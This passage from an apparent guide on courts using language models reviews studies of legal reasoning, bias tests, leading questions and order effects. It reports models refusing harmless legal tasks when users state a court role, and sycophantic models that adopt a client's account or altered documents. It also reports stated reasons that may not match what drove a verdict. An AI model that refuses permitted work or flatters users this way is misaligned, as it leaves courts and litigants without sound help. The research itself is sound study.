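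This is the best evidence that a model can help a court read a contract, but it is less direct evidence about ordinary meaning. The hidden terms had correct answers because the parties had written them down, whereas a dispute over "landscaping" is about the meaning of a word already on the page. A model that can predict what two companies agreed may also still be wrong about how a homeowner would understand an insurance policy. The 60% figure matters too, because a party who negotiated an unusual term is most likely to lose if a court assumes the usual one.

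Arbel and Hoffman also suggest that parties could name a model in a "Choice of Model" clause in their contract. That would stop each side from shopping for a favourable model after a dispute began, and the parties would at least have consented to the choice. The clause would not help people bound by a criminal statute, because the statute applies without their agreement.

### Reporting every wording and model

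The prenuptial agreement shows how easily two people could present opposite results without lying. Grimmelmann and colleagues made the question multiple choice and then swapped the options. The table gives each model's preferred filing and the probability it assigned to that option. These models date from 2024 or earlier and have successors.

| Model | "First" listed as option A | "Second" listed as option A |
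|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | First (91%) | Second (91%) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | First (96%) | Second (94%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | First (100%) | Second (59%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | Second (90%) | Second (100%) |

The wife's lawyer could report that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave one filing a probability of 91%, and the husband's lawyer could report 91% for the other. Even if both published the full question and answer, as Newsom recommended, the judge would not know that the model was choosing whichever filing was listed as option A. Asking a second model might make matters worse, since Claude 3 Sonnet would confirm either result.

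Averaged over the two orders, GPT-3.5 Turbo's figures are (91 + 1) ÷ 2 = 46% for "first" and (2 + 91) ÷ 2 = 46.5% for "second", so the model has no real preference. Claude 3 Opus averages 95% for "second". It passed this test, but that does not show that ordinary people would choose the same reading.

A simple count would be misleading here. "Second" leads by five answers to three only because Opus chose the second filing both times. The other three models chose whichever option came first. An honest report would include both facts, and a judge who read them would probably give the models little weight.

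Anyone who relies on such answers should therefore report:

- every wording tried, including those that gave unhelpful answers
- every model, with its version, settings and the date
- how many times they asked each question, and whether they started a new chat each time
- all the answers, or a table showing how many supported each reading

It is best to choose the wordings and models before seeing any answers, because a reader cannot tell from a published list whether failures were left out. The wordings should at least include versions with the options in reverse order, and both positive and negative forms of the question. Leading questions need a separate test.

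Even a complete report addresses only reliability. To find out whether the answers match what ordinary people understand, someone has to ask ordinary people. In *Snell*, Newsom dismissed surveys as "wildly impractical" for routine use, but Purushothama and colleagues used answers from about 1,300 people whom researchers had recruited online. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested in court that the most useful way to settle such questions would be to poll 100 ordinary speakers. A party could afford such a poll when a single clause is worth millions, as in the divorce case.

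## Applying the law to the facts of a case

Once a court knows what a rule says and what its words mean, it has to apply the rule to the facts. At this step, a model can reach the right result through reasoning that would give the wrong result in the next case.

### Right results and sound reasons

In Westmark, where *Hale v Dunmore Storage* binds trial judges, Mr Amin stored his piano with Dunmore under a contract that excludes "damage by water". An employee left a roof hatch open, and rain ruined the piano. Two models each draft a decision in Mr Amin's favour. The first draft's reason is that the clause is unfair to a private customer. The second draft's reason is that the clause does not cover the employee's carelessness because it does not mention negligence.

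Only the second draft applies *Hale*. The first relies on paragraph 7, a non-binding remark about a different kind of clause. If a restaurant sued over tables it stored under the same contract, it would lose on the first draft's reasoning, because it is not a private customer, but win on the second's.

Good legal reasoning can also lead to the wrong result if it starts from a wrong fact. If Mr Amin's own removal men left the hatch open, the wrong side wins even in a draft that applies *Hale* correctly to "Dunmore's negligence". A court therefore has to check the result and the reasoning separately.

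The losing party also needs the court's reasons to decide whether to appeal, and the appeal court needs them to find the mistake. Paar (2026) argues that AI falls short on three of a judge's core capabilities: justifying decisions with reasons, the social skills to find facts, and the legal skills to assess them. Experiments on the legal skills show more mixed results.

### A war-crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. They used four versions of the appeal, portraying the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically and making the lower court's decision either consistent or inconsistent with precedent. Someone who applied only the law would respond to the precedent and ignore the portrayal.

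GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the portrayal, whereas the judges were influenced only by the portrayal. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran then tried several ways of wording the prompt to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked.

With thirty-one judges spread over four versions, each version had only about eight. That is too few to show that precedent has no effect on judges, though the result makes a large effect less likely.

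### A car accident and two states' laws

In a later paper, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on a case about a car crash. As Lawtee describes it in *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, someone gives a friend a lift, the friend is hurt in the crash, and the judge has to decide which state's law applies. The researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the court had to use a rule or a standard.

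Courts can decide which state's law governs an injury by a rule or by a standard. Under the rule, they apply the law of the place where the injury happened. The standard leaves more to judgement, because they must decide which state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time. The judges did so 52% of the time, and choosing between two states' laws at random would be right about 50% of the time.

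The judges' answers came from an earlier experiment, reported in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023). The judges showed no bias towards the more sympathetic party, though they somewhat favoured plaintiffs. Those who were supposed to apply the standard tended to decide as the older rule would have required. Even the decisions of judges applying the rule were less predictable than the researchers had expected.

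GPT-5's perfect score is impressive, but it covers only versions of a single accident. Spamann and Klerman published their results two years before GPT-5 came out, so its training text may have included discussions of the experiment. When a legal standard is open-ended, which answer counts as correct also depends partly on the researchers' own view of the law. Both GPT-4o and GPT-5 now have successors.

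### Fewer irrelevant influences or a blind spot

These results can be read in the models' favour. People in the same legal position should get the same result, whether or not the judge likes them. Judges promise to decide cases this way, and a model's output meets that standard if it isn't changed by legally irrelevant details that make a party sympathetic.

The other reading is that judges have learned something the model has not. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner pointed out that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. Models learn from published opinions, which contain the formal reasons for a decision but not everything that influenced the judge. *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (Norton and Rapoport, 2025), by a bankruptcy judge and a law professor,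 quotes Posner and Saran's suggestion that departing from rules can be a strength.

The disagreement is about whether the judges had good grounds for departing from the law. The car accident case offers little sign that they did, since sympathy did not explain their answers and Posner said that some had made factual or legal errors. The war-crimes appeal looks more like a use of discretion, but the law does not give judges discretion to be quietly moved by a defendant's portrait. It is easier to defend a judge who openly explains why a rule should give way.

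Neither experiment tested the kind of case where discretion matters most, such as sentencing an offender or deciding where a child should live. In these cases, the law often makes personal circumstances relevant, and ignoring them would be a legal error. Sympathetic but legally irrelevant facts did not affect GPT-4o's decisions, but this does not show whether it would give enough weight to hardship that is legally relevant.

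### Which facts drive the verdict

Posner also warned in the lecture that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) write in *Know Your Limits* that it is unclear whether models do well on reasoning tasks through faithful inference or through shortcuts. In *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which by measuring how the facts of a case affect a model's verdict.

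1. Legal experts chose ten informative phrases in a short account of a case, such as "with an axe".
2. A program hid the phrases in every possible combination, which gave 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the case.
3. For each version, it calculated how strongly the model favoured the verdict. If *p* is the probability of a one-token verdict, the score is ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds.
4. It then looked for a small set of phrase combinations whose effects added up to those scores. Some combinations have an effect only when all their phrases are visible, and others when at least one is.

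For two phrases that matter only together, the calculation is:

Joint effect = score with both − score with the first only − score with the second only + score with neither

Suppose the score is 0 with both phrases hidden, 1 with only "chased" visible, 2 with only "with an axe" visible and 5 with both visible. The joint effect is 5 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 2, so the two phrases together raise the score by 2 points more than the sum of their separate effects.

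Sixteen legal experts and volunteers then sorted the phrases into relevant, irrelevant and forbidden. Forbidden phrases mostly described acts by someone other than the defendant. When a combination had an effect only if all its phrases were present, the researchers counted it as sound if it included a relevant phrase and no forbidden one. When any one phrase was enough, they divided the effect equally among the phrases and counted the share from relevant phrases as sound.

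In one case, Andy and Bob argue with Charlie. Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites him, causing a slight injury. Bob hits Charlie with a shovel, and Charlie dies. SaulLM-7B, a small model trained on legal texts, gave the correct verdict of assault for Andy. The table shows how some of the phrases individually affected that verdict.

| Phrase | Whose conduct it describes | Effect on the score for "assault" by Andy |
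|---|---|---|
| "slightly injured" | Andy's | +0.47 |
| "bit" | Andy's | +0.33 |
| "with a shovel" | Bob's | +0.93 |
| "injuring" | Bob's | +0.19 |
| "death" | Bob's | −1.04 |

Bob's shovel supported the verdict against Andy more than Andy's bite did. The shovel's effect was +0.93, which multiplies the odds of a one-token verdict by about 2.5. The death lowered the score by almost as much, so two facts about the wrong man nearly cancelled out. Weighted by strength, only 41.5% of the effects were sound. BAI-Law-13B, a Chinese legal model, also gave a correct verdict, with 44.5% of its effects sound.

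Chen and colleagues ran the same analysis on four models, using 100 cases from each of five collections. More than half of the effects were unsound, and the two models built for law had the same problem. Large opposing effects were also common, and in 14 of the 15 pairings of a model with a collection, more than 60% of the effects cancelled out. A verdict that depends on errors cancelling out may change in a new case where only one of them occurs.

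The labels are debatable, however. Two men who attack someone together can share responsibility for the result, so a lawyer would consider what Bob did before deciding that Andy was guilty only of assault. Three of the sixteen annotators marked "hit" as relevant to Andy. A model that takes account of the shovel is not necessarily confusing the two men, although it is hard to see why Bob's weapon should make *assault* by Andy more likely.

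The models were also small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the method scored the verdict directly, without letting the model write out its reasoning first. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. But the experts deliberately chose simple, uncontroversial cases, so difficult law does not explain the errors.

A model would not be safe just because a high share of its effects were sound. In a robbery case, more than 80% of SaulLM's effects were sound, yet changing the victim's job from judge to volunteer switched its answer from "robbery" to "not mentioned".

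### Six ways of supplying the law

Few courts could do such an audit, because it requires access to a model's internal numbers. But they can control what the model receives and what it has to write. Legal doctrine is the established structure of rules and tests that judges use to justify decisions. In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) tested whether it can also constrain models.

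One study used 13 cases from the European Court of Human Rights on freedom of assembly, which Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects. In one case, police used water cannon on demonstrators near the Iraqi border, and an applicant broke her hip. The court first asks whether Article 11 covers the event and whether the state interfered with it. If both are true, the interference is lawful only if it was provided for by law, had a legitimate aim and was "necessary in a democratic society".

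Each model received a short official description of the facts and had to write a judgment. The researchers tested six ways of supplying the law on seven model configurations: GPT-4o, GPT-5 at low and high reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. The table gives averages across all seven.

| What the model received besides the facts | Same result as the court | Score for the written answer (0 to 1) |
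|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.9% | 0.64 |
| An outline of the legal test, with 16 questions | 74.9% | 0.64 |
| Passages retrieved from the court's own guide to Article 11 | 80.2% | 0.68 |
| Material from a map linking each part of the test to questions and cases | 87.2% | 0.71 |
| The passages and the map material, side by side | 90.1% | 0.71 |
| Both, combined into an outline for the particular case | 95.6% | 0.78 |

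Stating the legal test made no significant difference to either measure. One likely reason is that the case descriptions already gave the models much of the test. The sample description in the paper ends with the court's questions to the parties, including whether there was an interference, whether the law provided for it and whether it was necessary. A clerk who pastes in only the facts doesn't give the model these questions, so stating the test might matter more in ordinary use.

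The combined outline did best. To make it, GPT-5 listed the questions the case raised, attached passages and precedents to each, then marked the ones likely to be decisive. It was told not to predict the answers. The model writing the judgment then had to answer every question explicitly. The gain over the facts alone was 22.7 percentage points, although with so few cases the true gain could plausibly be from about 10 to 35.

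Some results were worse than the averages suggest. GPT-5 on its high setting matched the court 85% of the time when given only the facts, but only 54% when also given the retrieved passages. Adding relevant law can evidently make a strong model perform worse. These results are also a reason for caution about GPT-5's perfect score on the car accident.

Retrieval improved the written reasons most in their use of precedent and references to sources. Without it, the models often reached the court's result but could rarely cite the specific decisions and paragraphs that a judgment needs. Other models did most of the grading, which introduces errors of its own.

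Engel and colleagues also calculated a composite score that includes the quality of the retrieved material, and retrieval looks much more helpful on that score. The comparison seems unfair, because the published composite scores for the two methods without retrieval are three-quarters of their answer scores. Under the paper's formula, the composite and answer scores for those two methods should be equal.

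Even so, the composite score was a poor guide to whether an answer reached the right result. In a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct one would score higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A judge therefore cannot assume that a well-argued draft has reached the right result.

### Thirteen cases and possible memorisation

The researchers used only 13 cases because they wanted decisions that at least two of the models could not have seen. If a judgment was in a model's training text, the model may recall the result instead of working it out. The training text of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 ended before the court decided any of the 13. Given only the facts, GPT-4o matched the court in 77% of its answers and DeepSeek-R1 in 64%. Given the combined outline, GPT-4o matched it in 100% and DeepSeek-R1 in 85%.

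The other models were trained on later text, which may have included some of the decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the court every time from the facts alone, and the experiment can't show whether that was skill or memory. Gemini 3 Pro's training text ended in the same month as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but it matched the court only 38% of the time.

Engel and colleagues argue that models which had memorised the decisions would not have improved when given more doctrine. The improvement rules out perfect recall, but a retrieved passage could still help a model recall a case it had partly memorised.

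The answers could also have leaked to the two older models. GPT-5, whose training text ran until September 2024, wrote the combined outlines for every model. The guide was a 2025 edition, and the paper does not mention removing the test cases from it. If the guide discussed one of them, the retrieved text could have included the answer. The gains for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear.

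The test has only 13 cases, so each one changes a model's score by 7.7 percentage points. The paper does not report how many of the 13 ended in a violation, so readers cannot compare the models with a program that always answers "violation". Results may differ in other areas of law that have less orderly tests or no official guide.

### Setting the task and reading the answer

The evidence supports giving a model the governing test and the authorities behind it, organized by the question each authority answers. Supplying relevant passages without that structure is riskier, judging by GPT-5's results. Someone with legal training should confirm the test first, because a model can correctly apply a test that is itself wrong.

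The model should then have to address every element. The less successful outline in the experiment let models skip questions they considered irrelevant, while the best method required an explicit answer to each one. The two methods differed in other ways too, so the requirement may not explain the gain, but it does make a missing step visible. For Mr Amin's claim, the answer might look like this:

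| Element | Authority | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a Dunmore employee act carelessly? | Westmark's general law of negligence | Shift log, page 12: an employee opened the hatch | Manager's statement, page 31: the removal men opened it |
| Did that carelessness ruin the piano? | Westmark's general law of negligence | Repairer's report, page 18 | None found |
| Does the clause clearly cover negligence? | *Hale*, paragraphs 5 and 6 | None found | Contract, clause 9: "damage by water" |

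The first row shows that the case depends on a disputed fact, so the judge has to decide whom to believe. A fluent draft could have presented that fact as settled in half a sentence. An entry of "None found" is only a reason to check, because models are poor at detecting what is missing.

Where an element calls for discretion, such as whether a restriction was "necessary", the model can list the considerations on each side with their sources and let the judge weigh them. The prompt should also state which personal circumstances the law makes relevant, because a model that follows rules closely may otherwise leave them out.

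A reviewer can check the reasons against the record by opening each cited page and confirming both that the event happened and who did what. In Charlie's case, "the victim was struck with a shovel" is true, but it is not a reason to convict Andy of assault. The reviewer can also delete a fact that the stated reasons do not rely on and run the request again in a new chat. If the result changes, the reasons were probably incomplete.

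A similar change can help expose memorisation when a court tests a tool on decided cases. The tester alters a decisive fact so that the law requires the opposite result. For example, if the contract in *Hale* had expressly excluded liability for negligence, the reason Ms Hale won would no longer apply. A model that still gives the published result, for the published reasons, may be reproducing the decision from its training data rather than using the altered facts.

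## Testing whether the parties' identity or a leading question changes the answer

The result of a case should change when a decisive fact changes, but not when a legally irrelevant one does. A court can therefore test a model for bias by changing legally irrelevant facts and checking whether the model's answer stays the same.

### Counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair is two versions of a case that differ in one legally irrelevant detail. For example, a tester could change only the customer's sex in Mr Amin's claim over his ruined piano to see whether it affects a model's decision.

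1. The tester chooses a detail that should make no difference under the law governing the case, here whether the customer is a man or a woman.
2. The tester writes a second version that changes only that detail, so "Mr Amin" becomes "Ms Amin" and "he" becomes "she".
3. The model answers the same question about each version several times, with the same settings and a new chat each time. If it saw both versions in one chat, it could notice the difference and make its answers match.
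4. The tester does the same with many other cases and compares the answers.

The first step needs a lawyer, because a detail that is irrelevant in one case can be relevant in another. If Mr Amin had a conviction for theft, it would not affect whether "damage by water" covers Dunmore's negligence. But if a court were sentencing him for another theft, many legal systems would allow a longer sentence because of that conviction.

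Age can matter in the same way. Chinese criminal law has special rules for defendants under 18 or over 75, so a model that gives a 17-year-old a shorter sentence than a 30-year-old may simply be applying the law. A tester could compare defendants aged 30 and 50 instead.

### Telling bias from random variation

Models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Suppose a tester writes 100 storage cases, each in two versions, one with a male customer and one with a female customer, and asks two models who should win.

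| Number of cases out of 100 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The winner changed with the customer's sex | 12 | 12 |
| The customer won only as a woman | 6 | 11 |
| The customer won only as a man | 6 | 1 |
| The winner changed when the tester repeated the same version | 12 | 2 |

Model A's answers changed just as often when the tester repeated the same version, and the changes favoured neither sex, so they look like random variation. Eleven of Model B's 12 changes favoured women. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 0.6% of the time (26 ÷ 4,096).

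Model A is still unfair to customers who lose by chance. A court can discover this by asking the same question twice, but it would need counterfactual pairs to discover Model B's bias.

Testing many details produces false alarms. If a tester checks 96 details and flags any result that chance would produce 10% of the time, about ten details will look like sources of bias even if the model has none.

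### Prison sentences and 65 changed details

*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents JudiFair, a large test of this kind based on 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. The test varies 65 details, or "labels", such as the defendant's gender, the victim's religion, the judge's age and whether the court broadcast the trial. The labels have 161 possible values in total, which gives 177,100 versions of the case facts.

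Each version included a statement such as "Defendant is female." The model had to act as a Chinese judge and give a prison sentence in months. Legal experts excluded cases in which a label was legally relevant. For example, they left out bribery and other official misconduct when varying the defendant's occupation.

The researchers tested 16 models, released between January 2024 and January 2025, and used three measures:

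- **Inconsistency** is the share of judgments for which the model's answer changes when the label changes.
- **Bias** is a consistent shift towards longer or shorter sentences for one value of a label.
- **Imbalanced inaccuracy** means that the model's sentences are further from the real ones for one group than for another.

A model can be biased even when it is equally inaccurate for both groups. In the paper's example, a man and a woman were each sentenced to 150 months, but the model gives 100 months for the man and 200 for the woman. The bias is large, even though both answers are wrong by 50 months.

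The researchers ran 15 of the models at the setting that makes answers least random for their main results. Inconsistency ranged from 7.5% to 58.8%, with a median of about 17%. At a more random setting, it ranged from 28% to 84%. A high inconsistency score is therefore weak evidence that a model is responding to the label.

Fourteen of the 15 models showed more bias than chance would explain. Each of the 14 had between 19 and 39 statistically significant effects out of a possible 96, whereas chance would produce about ten. Significant effects can still be small, so the table gives the size of some of them.

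| Change in the case | Model | Approximate effect on the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Female defendant instead of male | Gemini Flash 1.5 | 11% longer |
| Female defendant instead of male | Qwen2.5 72B | 4% shorter |
| Ethnic-minority defendant instead of Han Chinese | Mistral NeMo | 13% shorter |
| Defendant with no savings instead of a million yuan | Mistral NeMo | 12% shorter |
| Defendant with no savings instead of a million yuan | Qwen2.5 72B | 2% shorter |
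| Judge with no savings instead of a million yuan | LFM 7B | 40% shorter |

Most of the significant effects were between 1% and 13%. An 11% increase adds about four months to a three-year sentence. The 40% effect is an outlier and came from a detail about the judge that no real judgment would mention.

In the paper's detailed tables, at least five models gave women significantly longer sentences, and at least three gave them shorter ones. These results do not support the paper's summary, which states that when gender had a significant effect, models generally treated women more leniently, as human decision-makers do.

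Fourteen of the 15 models were also less accurate for some groups than for others. On average, the models' sentences differed from the real ones by about 65 months, so a court could not use them for sentencing even if they treated every group alike. A model that matched the real sentences could still be unfair, because the judges who gave them may have been biased. The more accurate models tended to show more bias.

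Some of the measured bias may come from the test itself. The added sentence sometimes contradicted the facts of the case, and when it did, the researchers told the model to follow the added sentence. Some labels also carry real information. Higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so a model that gives a longer prison sentence in a higher court may be inferring that the crime was worse.

Most of the models were also small or medium-sized, and all have successors. Newer models may still have the problem, since GPT-5.4 made errors on the bias items in *TriBench-Ko*.

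### Parenting time in a Czech divorce

A person planning a divorce may ask a chatbot how a court would divide the children's time. Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLMs*, gave four models a realistic Czech case and asked for a percentage split. One version named the parents Adam and Eve, and the other called them Parent1 and Parent2. The researchers then gave one parent one of nine problems, such as depression, heavy drinking or violence towards the other parent, and repeated each combination 20 times.

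Adam and Eve are not a clean counterfactual pair. Eve took parental leave and earns less, and Parent2 has the same history in the neutral version. The effect of the names is therefore the extra time Eve gets compared with Parent2, minus the extra time Adam gets compared with Parent1:

Effect of names = (Eve − Parent2) − (Adam − Parent1)

The table gives the average share of time for the parent with the problem. The last column, which applies this formula, is not in the paper.

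| Model | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 | Effect of names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31% | 35% | 33% | 32% | 5 points for Eve |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 49% | 32% | 35% | 15 points for Eve |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 33% | 27% | 30% | 5 points for Eve |
| Llama 3.3 | 38% | 41% | 39% | 42% | None |

Llama gave Eve more time than Adam, but it gave Parent2 more than Parent1 by the same margin, so the names made no difference on average.

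The researchers ran no significance tests but reported how much the answers varied. When the parent drank heavily, GPT-5 nano gave Adam 28% on average and Eve 32%. Repeated answers typically differed from these averages by 10 points or more, so the 4-point gap could easily be chance. When the parent tightly controlled the children's social contacts, Claude gave Adam 34.5% and Eve 60%. Its answers varied by only a few points, so chance cannot explain that gap.

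Some of Claude's results are so strange that they may be recording errors. When the parent had repeatedly hurt the children, Claude gave Adam 8%, Parent2 3% and Eve 67%, and its answers for Eve varied enormously. The percentages may sometimes have been in the wrong order, so that 5% for Eve became 95%. This is hard to check because the researchers did not keep most of the full answers, but if this happened, the 15-point effect is too high.

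### Public anger and Chinese labour awards

Public opinion about a type of dispute is also legally irrelevant to what a particular employer owes a worker. Xie, He and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety in Judicial AI*, had five models predict the compensation in 10,000 Chinese labour cases from 2019 to 2021. The models answered once under an instruction to apply only labour law, and once with figures on public opinion, including the number of comments on a topic and the share that were negative. These figures came from 309,642 comments on the video platform Douyin.

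| Model | Average excess over the court's award, without opinion data | With opinion data |
|---|---|---|
| farui-plus | 85% | 287% |
| ChatGLM-4-9B | 126% | 146% |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 40% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82% | 165% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52% | 78% |

If a court had awarded 10,000 yuan, an excess of 287% would mean the model awarded 38,700 yuan. But a few small court awards can distort these averages. If a model awards 5,000 yuan where the court awarded 100, the excess is 4,900%, which would outweigh dozens of nearly correct answers.

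The opinion data did not always increase the error. In cases about elementary occupations, such as cleaning and labouring, the data raised farui-plus's average excess from 37% to 1,568% but lowered DeepSeek's from 72% to 43%.

The opinion data also replaced the original legal context in the prompt, so the missing legal instructions could partly explain the higher awards. A cleaner test would keep those instructions and add the opinion data in two versions that differ only in whether the share of negative comments is high or low.

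### Leading questions

People who ask about a case often reveal the answer they want. Testers can measure the effect on the model's answer much as they would measure bias, by keeping the case the same and changing how the user presents it.

| What changes | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| The user's view | "I think Dunmore should win. Does the clause protect it?" | "I think Mr Amin should win. Does the clause protect Dunmore?" |
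| The order | Dunmore's argument comes first | Mr Amin's argument comes first |
| The user's role | No role stated | "I work for the Court of Appeal." |

Testing leading questions in both directions is better than comparing one leading question with a neutral one, because a model might agree with a leading question that happens to suggest the right answer. *SWAY* (2026) used this method on moral dilemmas, preferences between answers, and debates. The six models it tested mostly agreed more with a position when the question leaned towards it than when the question leaned away. One exception was Claude Haiku, which on average went slightly against the leading question in the debates.

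In legal advice, overcompliance (changing an answer to suit the user) can look like competent work. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultations over several messages, describes models that accepted a client's account without checking it, then supported it with real legal knowledge. The test can detect this because it also compares the advice with the court record. A client who sees only the advice would find an argument that answers every worry they raised.

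Letting a model reason in writing helps somewhat. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), which did not test legal tasks, models gave way to the prompt less often when they reasoned in writing, especially if their original answer had been right. They gave way more often when that answer had been wrong or when the prompt appealed to an authority. A judge's hint may therefore have the most influence on hard legal questions, where a model is most likely to be unsure.

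Models can also rely too much on the documents a party supplies. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) asked seven models 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how EU laws affect one another, such as whether one repeals another. GPT-OSS 120B answered 62.6% correctly from memory and 92.5% when it had the real documents. When the researchers subtly altered dates, exceptions or other details in the documents, it scored 13.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had the best score of the seven with the altered documents, 31.8%.

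That result is partly a side effect of models relying on the text in front of them more than on their memory, which is what courts want in legal research. A lawyer who saw only the altered text might also be misled. But the prompt allowed the models to disregard misleading material, and they often abandoned answers they had got right from memory. A clerk who gives a model only one party's documents should therefore get the statutes from an official source rather than from that party.

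### Who goes first and who argues better

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's decision depends on which side's argument it reads first. They used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed, so competent lawyers could defend either result. Four models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 model set-ups acted as judges.

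Reversing the order of the parties changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge model. Deciding by coin toss would change the winner in 50% of trials, so the worst model was less consistent than chance. Some of the changes may have been random, and easier cases would probably produce fewer. But a court that asks a model only once can't tell whether the order of the parties decided the answer.

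The researchers also measured how much the quality of advocacy mattered. They assigned the advocates to the two sides at random, so an advocate whose arguments made no difference would win about half the time. Stronger advocates typically won between 58% and 71% of the time. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge model.

Judges are supposed to respond to good arguments, so a model that does the same isn't necessarily at fault. Suttle and Lillis point out that a model might seem hard to persuade only because it cannot tell strong arguments from weak ones and picks whichever side comes first. But if the better advocate wins 90% of the time in cases that could go either way, a person without a lawyer has little chance against a company with a good one. The human judge would have to look for the points that person failed to make.

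First impressions may matter for a similar reason. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) used 20 models as simulated jurors. The models' early impressions tended to persist, and an emotional statement from the defendant could help or harm the defence.

### Claiming to work for a court

Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* that a model can become less helpful when users state their role, as guides to using models often advise. The researchers tested four small open models that a court can run on its own computers to keep case files confidential.

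The researchers began with 1,000 harmless English prompts, on subjects such as violence and sex, that models sometimes mistake for harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and Apertus 8B refused significantly more often when the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or "legal counsel working for a national supreme court". For Gemma and Apertus, these truthful-sounding claims caused more refusals than telling the models to ignore their safety rules. Qwen 3 8B refused only 21 of the 1,000 prompts when no role was stated, and the claims made no significant difference.

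They then asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of facts in Swiss criminal judgments. The table shows how often each model refused, with and without the supreme-court claim.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Apertus 8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18.8% → 69.0% | 1.4% → 3.9% | 0.5% → 0.1% | 0.2% → 0.2% |
| French | 12.5% → 23.4% | 1.1% → 19.3% | 0.4% → 0.1% | 0.0% → 0.1% |
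| German | 25.6% → 28.5% | 0.8% → 2.5% | 0.1% → 0.1% | 0.1% → 0.4% |

Across the three languages, Llama's refusals rose from 19.0% to 40.3%. An earlier version of the study, *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (June 2026), had only 30 real documents, so these figures are much stronger evidence. They don't show why the claim has this effect. The researchers suggest that criminal cases may already resemble the requests that models learn to refuse, and that adding the claim is enough to make the model refuse some of them.

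A refusal is easier to notice than an omission, but it can still cause unfairness. If a model helps with fraud cases but refuses sexual-assault cases, the sexual-assault cases may take longer to decide. Gemma and Qwen almost never refused the real paragraphs, so a court can largely avoid the problem by testing several models on its own files, with and without a stated role.

### Human judges as a baseline

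A biased model could still be an improvement if judges are more biased. Hu and colleagues cite research in which Chinese courts punished migrants from rural areas more harshly, and other research suggesting that judges see people without a lawyer as less competent. Xie and colleagues cite evidence that strong public opinion can lead judges to rule more harshly. In the war-crimes experiment, a sympathetic portrait of the defendant influenced federal judges but not GPT-4o.

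None of this shows whether models or judges are more biased overall. Court records cannot answer that question, because real cases differ in many ways. In 2024, Czech courts gave mothers sole custody in 64.5% of cases, down from 86.6% in 2012, according to figures that Harašta and colleagues cite. Bias may explain some of the gap between mothers and fathers, but some may exist because more mothers had been the main carer or because many fathers did not ask for custody. A fair comparison would give judges and models the same counterfactual pairs, which the Chinese and Czech studies did not do.

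If every court in a country used the same model, it could put the same group at a disadvantage in all of them, including on appeal, even if it were no more biased than the average judge. Judges have different biases, so an appeal from one judge's decision may reach another who does not share the first one's.

### Removing names and combining models

Removing names is easy, and in the Czech study it reduced the gap between the parents for three of the four models. But other details can reveal the same information or affect the answer themselves. When one parent had moved the children to Prague without the other's consent, Gemini gave Adam 33% of the time and Eve 74%, a gap of 41 points. With neutral labels, the gap was still 23 points, perhaps because Parent2 had taken parental leave.

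A court could also remove the mention of parental leave, but who has cared for the children may be relevant to their interests. Removing every clue to a person's identity can therefore remove facts that the law requires the judge to consider. It is safer to remove only details that a lawyer has confirmed are irrelevant, run the model on the case with and without them, and look closely at any case where the answer changes.

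Combining several models helps only if their biases differ. Gemini Flash 1.5 gave women sentences 11% longer and Qwen2.5 72B gave them sentences 4% shorter, so averaging the two would cancel part of the bias. But a defendant's wealth significantly affected the sentences given by 10 of the 13 models in Hu and colleagues' analysis, and at least eight of those 10 gave shorter sentences to defendants with no savings. The reductions were about 11% for GLM-4 Flash, 12% for Mistral NeMo and 6% for Phi 4. A court that averaged those three would still give the poorer defendant a sentence roughly 10% shorter, and the models' agreement would make the result look more reliable than it is.

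## Measuring the error rate before relying on the output

A published error rate comes from tests on other people's cases, usually with an older model. Courts, law firms and research teams that want to know how often a model will be wrong on their own work have to test it on a sample of that work and count the errors.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

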